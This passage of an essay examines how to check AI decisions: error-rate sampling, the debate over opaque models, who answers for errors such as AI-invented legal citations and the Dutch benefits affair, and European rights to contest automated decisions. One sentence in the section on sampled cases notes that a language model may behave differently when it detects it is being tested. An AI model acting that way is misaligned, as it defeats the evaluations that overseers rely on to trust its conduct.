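Human understanding may still fall further behind the proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that proofs could arrive faster than people can review them, The Decoder reports. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof. They can use the theorem in the meantime, because it is true whether or not they follow the argument.

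### Testing a program

Few AI results come with a proof, but some are much easier to check than to produce. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. If a program reports −7, 2 and 5, anyone can add them up. It is harder to confirm that no such numbers exist. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention an earlier result showing that a checker given a suitable proof can confirm even this answer in roughly *n* to the power of 1.5 steps, where *n* is the length of the list. For 10,000 numbers, that is about a million steps, compared with 100 million to solve the problem by the standard method, ignoring constant factors.

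People mostly check ordinary software by running tests. Suppose a model writes a program that divides a benefit advance into 24 monthly repayments. A tester can enter an advance of £600 and check that each repayment is £25. With £500, 24 repayments of £20.83 come to £499.92, so a careful tester also checks that the program collects the last 8p. Better still, she can test a rule that must always hold, such as that the repayments add up to the advance. If advances never exceed £2,000, a computer can test this rule on all 200,000 possible amounts in seconds, which shows whether the program ever breaks it.

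Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion tests a second. The tester has to choose which to try, and a fault may lie in a combination she didn't think of. She also needs a source for the expected answers. If the same model wrote both the program and the tests, and both wrongly have claimants repaying over 12 months, the tests won't catch the error. As with formal statements, somebody has to compare the tests with the actual rules.

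### Three hundred cases without an error

The decisions of a model that classifies benefit claims are even harder to check, because no short rule separates right answers from wrong ones. An office can still have experts thoroughly investigate a random sample of, say, 300 decisions, but even if they find no errors, the model may make some in other cases.

Let *p* be the share of all its decisions that are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all 300 are right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean sample would be. Statisticians commonly draw the line where its probability falls to 5%:

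(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The 300th root of 0.05 is about 0.9901, so *p* is about 0.0099. The office can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. The 95% refers to the method, which would set the limit too low at most one time in 20 if an office used it on many models.

When no errors are found, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate limit. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 cases without an error. If it found a single error among the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%. Even 1% may be too high, since a department that decides 200,000 claims a year could get up to 2,000 wrong.

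We also learn little about small groups from the overall result. If 15 of the 300 claims came from refugees, finding no errors only shows that the error rate for refugees is probably below 18%. The calculation is also valid only if the experts recognise every error. If they notice only 30% of errors, like the reviewer in the earlier example, and find none in 300 cases, the upper limit on the overall error rate is about 3.3%.

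The assumption most likely to fail is that future cases will resemble the sampled ones. Suppose a model gets 0.2% of ordinary claims wrong but 20% of claims with foreign documents, and only one claim in 100 has such documents. Its overall error rate is about 0.4%, and it has a 30% chance of passing the 300-case test without an error. If a new group of claimants then increases the share with foreign documents to one in five, the overall error rate rises to about 4%, even though the model hasn't changed and the test was done properly.

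The cases can also change in less predictable ways. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Fraudsters learn what the system lets through. When developers update the model, the old sample describes a system no longer in use. A language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. An office therefore has to keep sampling, and to start again after any substantial update.

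Some track records don't permit a calculation. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note, written two years earlier by one of the bloggers, on why people believed there was no much faster method for 3SUM. The main reason was that many people had tried to find one and failed. According to the note, this is not mathematical evidence, though it is worth mentioning. The attempts were not a random sample of all possible methods, so no probability can be calculated from them, even though decades of failure by experts sounds stronger than 300 files. The method that eventually worked was among those nobody had tried.

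### No right answer to test against

All this assumes that experts can say which decisions were wrong, and in hiring they often can't. A company might compare a model's scores with later performance reviews, but those reviews record managers' opinions and exist only for people the company hired, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Managers may also disagree about what makes a good colleague, in which case more data won't settle which applicant the model should have scored higher.

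Reliability is even harder to test in asylum decisions, which depend on whether a person would face persecution at home. If the state lets her stay, nobody finds out, and if it sends her back, it seldom learns what happened. Testers can easily measure only how often the model agrees with past officials. A model that matches 95% of their decisions reliably imitates them, including their mistakes and prejudices.

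Pamuk describes a policy that combines this problem with almost complete secrecy. In March 2025, the US State Department announced that an AI tool would scan foreign students' social media posts. Students whose posts showed support for Hamas or another group that the US lists as terrorist would lose their visas. A reported 1,400 visas were revoked in the first month and a half. The students received no evidence or grounds. A tester could measure how often the tool found posts that a given official would call supportive. But deciding what counts as support, and whether a post is grounds for revoking a visa, requires political and legal judgements that cannot be justified by the tool's accuracy.

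### The case for accepting reliable results

Several philosophers argue that people may use an opaque system if it has proved reliable. Buijsman disagrees but sets out their arguments fairly.

Alex John London (2019) writes about medicine, where doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. He argues that patients need correct diagnoses more than explanations. If an opaque model finds 95 of 100 tumours and an explainable one finds 90, a hospital that insists on the explainable model will miss five more tumours. This argument is powerful when a hospital faces that choice. But Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so a hospital should compare the models before it assumes one.

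Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that people can find any discrimination hidden in an opaque model by looking at the pattern of outcomes, and can correct it without understanding the model. The British fraud model partly supports her argument. The department found unequal referral rates this way, but it could do so only for the characteristics on which it had data.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) apply a theory of knowledge called *reliabilism*. On this view, a belief can be justified because it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. So a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends. They say their theory "makes no attempts to solve" opacity. Reliability, for them, requires more than a good test score. People must also build, use and maintain the system according to sound scientific and professional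 standards. This would rule out a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces, even if it did well on a test set, because experts have good reason to think that faces don't indicate criminality.

Buijsman first replies that being justified in *believing* a result differs from being justified in *acting* on it. He reads these arguments as relying on John Rawls's idea that a procedure such as a criminal trial can be just, though imperfect, if it reaches the right outcome often enough. By that standard, he argues, the accuracy that matters is that of the final decision, which usually depends on people as well as the model.

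He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Those without AI were right 55.5% of the time. Those who saw the output of a system with 86% accuracy were right 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another experiment, by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. A defender of reliability could accept these results and reply that organisations should test the person and the model together. That is sound advice, but it means a developer's accuracy figure cannot justify a decision by itself.

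### Owing people reasons

The deeper objection would stand even if every test were perfect. Suppose a court replaced its judges with a machine that reached correct verdicts more often than they did, but whose reasoning nobody could trace. Nobody could tell a defendant what case she had to answer, and she couldn't show that the machine had misread something. Many people would think the court had wronged her even if the verdict was correct.

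Philosophers differ on what is wrong with unexplained decisions. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to know how institutions decide about them so they can advocate for their own interests. Seth Lazar and Jocelyn Maclure argue that those who govern with AI need to explain themselves for their power to be democratically legitimate. Reuben Binns asks decision-makers to defend their systems by standards that all reasonable people could accept. All four treat the affected person as entitled to an account of the decision as well as a correct outcome.

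This is easiest to accept where one party has power over another and their interests may conflict. A patient usually shares her doctor's aim, can ask for a second opinion and can decline the treatment. A benefits claimant can't take her case elsewhere, and the department deciding it saves money if it refuses her. London's argument is therefore strongest in medicine, the setting he chose, and extending it to benefits or visas requires further argument.

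The duty to give reasons also depends on what the person can do with them. Pamuk is wary of explanations that only tell people what to change. She imagines parents whose child the state has removed based on a risk model's prediction. The authorities tell them they would get the child back if they gave up alcohol or moved house. The parents now know what to do, but they have to take the advice on trust, and the state has gained a say in how they live. They still lack a reason they could dispute, and they can't ask whether the model should count their address against them.

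Buijsman thinks officials can meet the duty without explaining the model, as long as they can explain the decision. He would give the AI a supporting role rather than let it effectively decide while a person checks its output. In an asylum case, for example, a model might find relevant reports about the applicant's country and flag where two interviews seem to conflict. An official could check these findings against the documents, ask the applicant about the conflict, and write a decision that doesn't mention the model.

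This is probably the best general answer available, but officials could abuse it. An official who has seen a score of "likely refusal" can search the file for something that supports it and then write respectable reasons. To find out whether the reasons determine the decision, an organisation could give some of the same files to officials who have not seen the score and compare the decisions. If the decisions often differ, the score is influencing them and the organisation has to defend the score.

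### Is this a double standard?

Human reasoning is opaque as well. Nobody can inspect the neurons that led a judge to a sentence, and people often decide for one reason and sincerely report another. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. We expect an official to explain in ordinary terms the considerations behind her decision, and they thought we should require no more than this for a machine's decision.

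*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a similar problem in government that is much older than AI. Since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways, American agencies have dealt with complicated technologies by growing more complex. Judges could not follow the science, so they increasingly checked that an agency had kept records, given reasons and followed the right steps. Confused by a technical case, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The procedures themselves became a burden. A recent revision of an air pollution standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number.

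It seems odd to reject an AI system for being hard to follow if courts already accept decisions they cannot evaluate. Caputo would still attach conditions to the use of such systems. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and a significant change to the model would trigger a new procedure. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The rule about changes makes sense because a sample of 300 cases can quickly go out of date. Audits will help less with asylum, where they can show whether a system treats similar cases alike but not whether it decides them correctly.

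Maclure objects that the double-standard argument compares a model with an isolated human mind, whereas institutions don't rely on isolated minds. A judge hears both sides, writes a judgment and faces an appeal, partly because people reason badly alone. This is a good objection, though it doesn't rule out similar arrangements for a model. Pamuk adds that a claimant can plead her case to a caseworker in person, and that advice from an algorithm is less likely to make sense to the person who has to follow it. A fault in a national system can also harm more people than one prejudiced official, because it can affect everyone the system scores.

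For some purposes, we can learn more about a model than about a person. An investigator can give a model the same file twice with only the nationality changed, but an official cannot judge the same file twice as if for the first time.

A human explanation has the advantage of committing the institution to a reason, whether or not it accurately describes what the official was thinking. If an official refuses an advance and writes that the bank account belonged to another person, the claimant can produce a bank statement in her own name, and a manager can ask why the office paid someone else in the same position last week. A 99% accuracy rate doesn't give either of them a reason for this decision that they can hold the department to.

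## Who answers when an approved result turns out wrong?

In 2023, the New York lawyer Peter LoDuca signed a court filing that relied on six cases that did not exist. His colleague Steven Schwartz had gotten them from ChatGPT, which also produced a false assurance that one of them was real. LoDuca, who hadn't used ChatGPT himself, didn't look up the cases before signing. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. The court didn't need to know why the model had generated fake cases, because anyone could discover they were fake by searching for them.

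It is much harder to say who should answer for a mistaken fraud flag or a missed heart murmur. Many people may have contributed to the error, and the person who approved the result may have had no real chance of noticing it. Philosophers and social scientists have described several ways in which no one, or the wrong person, can end up being held responsible in such cases.

### Too many people, or none

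In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of *many hands*. When many people contribute to a harmful result, the people who caused it most directly are often not the ones who made the decisions. A software company may have no single person in charge of every choice. Its engineers work in separate groups and reuse other people's code. Their program depends on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault.

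*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) shows how machine learning increases the number of people involved in producing a result. One group may choose the data and define the task, while another picks the type of model. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best, and somebody else monitors it in use. The developers may also have started from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the finished system treats foreigners unfairly, the bias could have entered at any of these stages and grown at the next.

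But people did make those choices. Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge", and much of that tracing is ordinary record-keeping.

Nissenbaum also warned that people would excuse harm by treating bugs as inevitable or by blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Learned models make it more convincing to call errors inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developer can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. That may be true, but somebody still decided that a 6% error rate was acceptable and can defend that decision.

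Matthias went further in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. Someone who uses an ordinary machine according to its manual controls it and answers for the consequences. If the machine doesn't work as the manual describes, the manufacturer answers instead. But suppose the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building gave that command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lifts have changed their own settings since they left the factory.

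Matthias did not think a human checker would close the gap. He discusses a system for diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, and points out that nobody would need it if a pathologist could check every result. That example has dated, since hospitals now use AI alongside experts too. But he also argued that people can't supervise a machine that has information they lack or that works too fast for them, and this is still true.

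Matthias infers too quickly that if nobody could predict an error, nobody is responsible for it. The lift company knew that some passengers would wait too long. Matthias replies that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. But people are often held responsible for risks they took knowingly. A driver who speeds through a village can't predict whom she will hit, and we still blame her when she hits someone. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

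The gap is therefore narrower than he suggests. It remains when a system harms someone even though people tested it carefully, disclosed its risks and had good reason to use it. Society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, as Matthias notes, so a victim can get compensation even if nobody deserves blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Unlike the lifts, many current models also stay fixed between updates, so an organisation can test the model it will use.

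### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more about who gets blamed than about a gap in responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technological system.

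One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. The pilots did make mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in an emergency. Blaming the crash only on "pilot error" leaves out the people who designed that arrangement.

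In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines the institutions that put people in this position. Governments often permit a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems look legitimate and let agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm. Taken together, Green and Elish describe a reviewer whose presence protects the agency that bought the algorithm, even though she cannot protect the public from it.

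The experiments on reviewers make Green's charge plausible, although people did improve on the AI at some tasks, such as identifying birds. An agency can answer him by showing that its own reviewers catch errors. If it has never checked whether they do, it has no basis for presenting them as a safeguard.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply the same criticism to the phrase "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing*. The title is modelled on *greenwashing*, which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly a company is. "Human in the loop" suits a remotely controlled robot, where information flows from the sensors to a person and instructions flow back to the motors. Most decision systems have no such loop, because their information comes from many sources and the outcome doesn't routinely flow back to each of them. In everyday speech, keeping somebody "in the loop" only means keeping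 them informed, so an organisation can use the phrase to suggest that a person controls a system when that person merely sees its output.

Vague claims that a person took part may benefit an organisation legally, because some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. (The next section covers how courts have interpreted that word.) Wilson and colleagues don't measure how common humanwashing is, but they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what reviewers actually do. They advise asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim.

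### The Dutch officials and meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) takes the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons and proposes two conditions for it. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in its design or use understands its capabilities and possible effects, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio returned to the idea in a 2021 paper on the responsibility gaps that followed from Matthias's argument.

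The Dutch childcare benefits affair failed the tracking condition badly. The tax authorities had a legitimate reason to stop payments to parents who weren't entitled to them. The relevant facts were whether a child had attended childcare and whether the parents had paid their share of the cost, and nationality establishes neither. The officials and rules around the algorithm also made no allowance for how serious a mistake was, so a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

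Tracing fails if we look only at the officials who reviewed high-risk claims, because they did not know why the system had selected those claims. But somebody decided to let the system use nationality, and somebody decided to suspend payments to the families it selected. They could have understood what they were doing, and what it might do to a family, without following the model's calculations.

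So a result can be traced to a person even when nobody can trace the reasoning behind it. This requires somebody to have understood the system's abilities and likely effects, and people can learn a good deal about both from tests. If nobody ran the tests, the result can't be traced to a person in this way, and the organisation does not yet have meaningful control and shouldn't use the system for serious decisions. If it does so anyway, whoever approved the decision should answer for taking that risk. General-purpose language models remain difficult because people keep discovering what they can do after their release, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard doesn't specify how much somebody has to know in advance.

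The parents paid first, often going into debt by tens of thousands of euros. The state later promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, so taxpayers bore much of the cost. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister afterwards. The data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for how they had processed nationality data, but the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authorities.

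Elish's account fits this case poorly because the public did not mainly blame the reviewing officials. Green's fits much better, because a person reviewed each selected claim and the review did not protect the families. Many other people also contributed to the harm, including the politicians who wrote the strict recovery rules and the judges who upheld them for years. None of this depended on a responsibility gap. An official with the time and authority could have found individual errors by checking childcare invoices and bank statements, and an auditor could have found the unequal treatment by comparing how often the system selected Dutch and non-Dutch parents.

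### Lawyers and invented cases

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In Britain, a barrister had counted 100 cases by October, including suspected ones (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

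These are counts of cases, not of sanctioned lawyers. People without a lawyer account for most of the American cases, according to a 2025 analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

When lawyers are responsible, they generally pay, though the amounts vary. A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, reportedly a national record, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge who had already ended a case as a sanction ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Clients can suffer too, since losing a case this way may cost them far more than the lawyer has to pay.

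The companies that make the AI tools seldom pay anything in these proceedings, and sometimes employers don't either. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and misrepresented real cases using nonexistent quotations. When he learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

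Lawyers are not usually a moral crumple zone here, because they have almost complete control over what they file and can look up the decisions they cite. A Nebraska Supreme Court case in December 2026 showed that their duty to verify citations depends little on the model's reasoning. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) recounts that a lawyer cited two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal, couldn't explain where they came from and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court never established their origin, but it removed the citations, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and noted that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

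It is less clear that punishing signers has reduced the number of errors. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, but he attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Brinsa's example of misquoted decisions suggests that some of the remaining errors will be harder to spot, because a search for the case name will find a real case.

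### Deloitte's partial refund

In 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic work that did not exist and included a made-up quotation attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

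Deloitte repaid only part of its fee, and no individual publicly took the blame. The department was also partly responsible, since it accepted and published the report without noticing the errors. Deloitte did not say outright that AI had caused them, but that made little difference to what it owed, because it had sold the government a report under its own name with false references.

Rudge found the errors when he recognised that an academic he knew of had not written a book attributed to her. A junior employee could have caught this before publication by checking a library catalogue. The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Rudge doubted that readers could still trust the recommendations, and his worry is reasonable. A false reference is easy to confirm, but it raises doubt about whether anyone checked the parts that are harder to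 verify. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reports AI-invented content in another large consultancy's work.

### When is it fair to hold the signer responsible?

In law and science, whoever signs the work usually answers for all of it. An American lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule that explicitly requires verification that the authorities cited in a filing exist and are cited accurately. Medical journals that follow the usual international recommendations do not accept an AI system as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The human authors must take responsibility for all of it, including any text that a model wrote.

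There is a good case for this rule. It gives the signer a reason to check before anyone is harmed. An affected person knows whom to ask, and the forum doesn't have to reconstruct what a model did. The lawyer is paid partly for putting her name to the document, so she can't reasonably keep the fee and blame a machine for the errors, and she can cite fewer cases if she doesn't have time to read them all.

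The rule is fair only if the signer can check the result, as she usually can with citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, or about 44 per paper. At a minute each, an author could confirm in under an hour that all 44 exist. Yet Yin conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references, and preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Authors could have prevented most of these errors, and many evidently did not check. That is a reason to enforce the rule more strictly, but it also shows that a signature alone is weak evidence that anyone checked.

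Checking is much harder for other signers. A person without a lawyer may not know how to search for a judgment or tell whether it supports her argument. She still has to correct her filing, but she deserves less blame than a professional who charges for the work. The doctors who listened to faint heart sounds could not look up the right answer. The Dutch officials had files to examine but no explanation for the flag, and a reviewer with two minutes per file may have time to do little more than sign.

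When a reviewer could not properly check a result, responsibility should move towards whoever could have made checking possible. A manager sets the workload, and a deployer decides whether to test the system and whether reviewers may refuse a result. A developer may know about weaknesses that nobody else can discover. If any of them withheld the time, authority or information the reviewer needed, they should answer for that, regardless of what the reviewer signed.

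One person can be fully responsible for an error while others are responsible too. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The judge could recognise his breach while accepting that he had had less chance than the others to prevent it.

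## What can an affected person legally demand?

A judge who finds invented cases in a filing can question the lawyer and fine her. Someone whose bank refuses her a loan has no such power over the bank, and may not know that a computer made the decision. *Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a result and have it reconsidered. It has grown in Europe in the past few years, mainly because courts have interpreted existing data protection law in favour of the people affected. It is still weak where a person formally makes the decision but relies heavily on a machine.

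### A refusal by computer

Suppose Amina, the loan applicant from the earlier example, lives in Germany and applies online. A credit agency sends her bank a score from a model whose reasoning nobody can trace, and the bank's website rejects her application within seconds.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or she explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision.

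Article 22 does not entitle Amina to the loan or to a second opinion from outside the bank, and it does not apply if a person genuinely made the decision. Other articles require organisations to tell people about automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions explaining an individual decision only in its preamble. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) describes one narrow reading, by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, under which people could learn how a system works in general but not the reasons for a decision against them.

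### Did the bank decide, or the credit agency?

Amina's bank might tell her that the agency did the scoring, while the agency might say that it only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a large credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

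The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice wanted to avoid a gap in the law: if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

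Amina can therefore take her questions to the agency if her bank draws strongly on the score. The Court did not say how strongly the bank must draw on it. If the bank lends to only 5 of every 1,000 applicants with scores like hers, the score effectively determines the outcome. If it lends to 400 of them after looking at their payslips, it is much less clear that the bank draws strongly on the score. Amina can't see these figures, but a data protection authority can demand them.

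### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what someone in Amina's position may learn. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the credit agency had assessed her.

The Court ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, briefly and in terms she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

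That is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling Amina that she would have passed with debts of €1,500. An agency can find one by rerunning its model, so the ruling doesn't require companies to abandon opaque models. The ruling also leaves companies some room to choose whichever explanation suits them. The words "actually applied" should help Amina if she can show that an explanation doesn't match how the model behaves. She could probably raise that objection to a rationale that a language model wrote afterwards.

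A company cannot refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Amina may therefore get only part of the information. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when trade secrets were at stake.

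The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken a similar approach in 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Metikoš reports that the court ordered the companies to disclose the factors behind automated decisions and their general weights, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. But it limited this right to fully automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority had granted a request in 2020 without requiring that the decision be fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision.

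A newer law largely removes the problem for consumer loans. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive required member states to apply new rules from 20 November 2026. These rules give applicants the right to get an explanation, state their view and have the decision reviewed whenever the credit assessment *involves* automated processing, even if an employee signed the refusal. Amina would probably do best to start with these rules, but benefits claimants and rejected job applicants can't use them.

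### When does a human reviewer count?

Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review can't be just symbolic. Otherwise, an organization could easily avoid Article 22 by having any employee click to approve a decision. Uber's dispute with its drivers shows how a court can apply these requirements.

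Four drivers sued after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the 2023 appeal, Uber said software first used dozens of rules to look for fraud. Two employees on its risk team then made the final decision. Its internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

The court did not accept this account of human involvement for three of the four drivers. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked these drivers for their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Cracow. The court could not identify a case in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account,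 and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

The test works well for opaque systems because a court can apply it without understanding the software. The court examines what the reviewers did, and the company bears much of the burden of proving it. An interview proves that somebody listened, but the reviewer may still have deferred to the software. A record of how often reviewers rightly overrule the software would be better evidence.

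The drivers won their case, but Uber did not immediately give them what the court had ordered. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In a separate case with a much larger penalty, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator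 CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", which makes this case simpler than the one about the risk team. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

Uber has appealed, and as of October no court had given a final ruling. The authority says the violations have stopped. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber says people now take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge them.

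The size of the fine gives other companies a strong reason to add a real review, but it does much less for the drivers, because the money goes to the Dutch state. The decision also came about six years after a French human rights league filed a collective complaint on behalf of 171 drivers in 2020, while a driver who loses his income needs somebody to look at his case within days.

### The AI Act's explanation right

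The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for systems that it classifies as *high-risk*. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits, though the credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Most of the duties apply even if a person makes the final decision.

| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
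| 12 | The system can automatically record events while it runs | Developer |
| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it | Mainly the developer, by design |
| 26 | Competent reviewers, monitoring, logs kept for at least six months, and notice to people the system helps to decide about | Deployer |
| 86 | A clear explanation, on request, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer |

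Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reviewers should know about automation bias, and two people must confirm a match for some biometric identification. Article 26 requires reviewers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority" (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). A manager who gives a reviewer two minutes per file, or punishes her for disagreeing with the system, would have trouble meeting that standard.

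Of these articles, only Article 86 lets Amina demand something for herself. If she thinks the bank or the developer has broken the others, she can complain to a supervisory authority, but the authority decides what to do. Article 86 doesn't require anyone to trace the model's reasoning. The bank could comply by saying that the score fell below its limit and that an employee then looked for evidence to outweigh it but found none. Amina could dispute each of those points.

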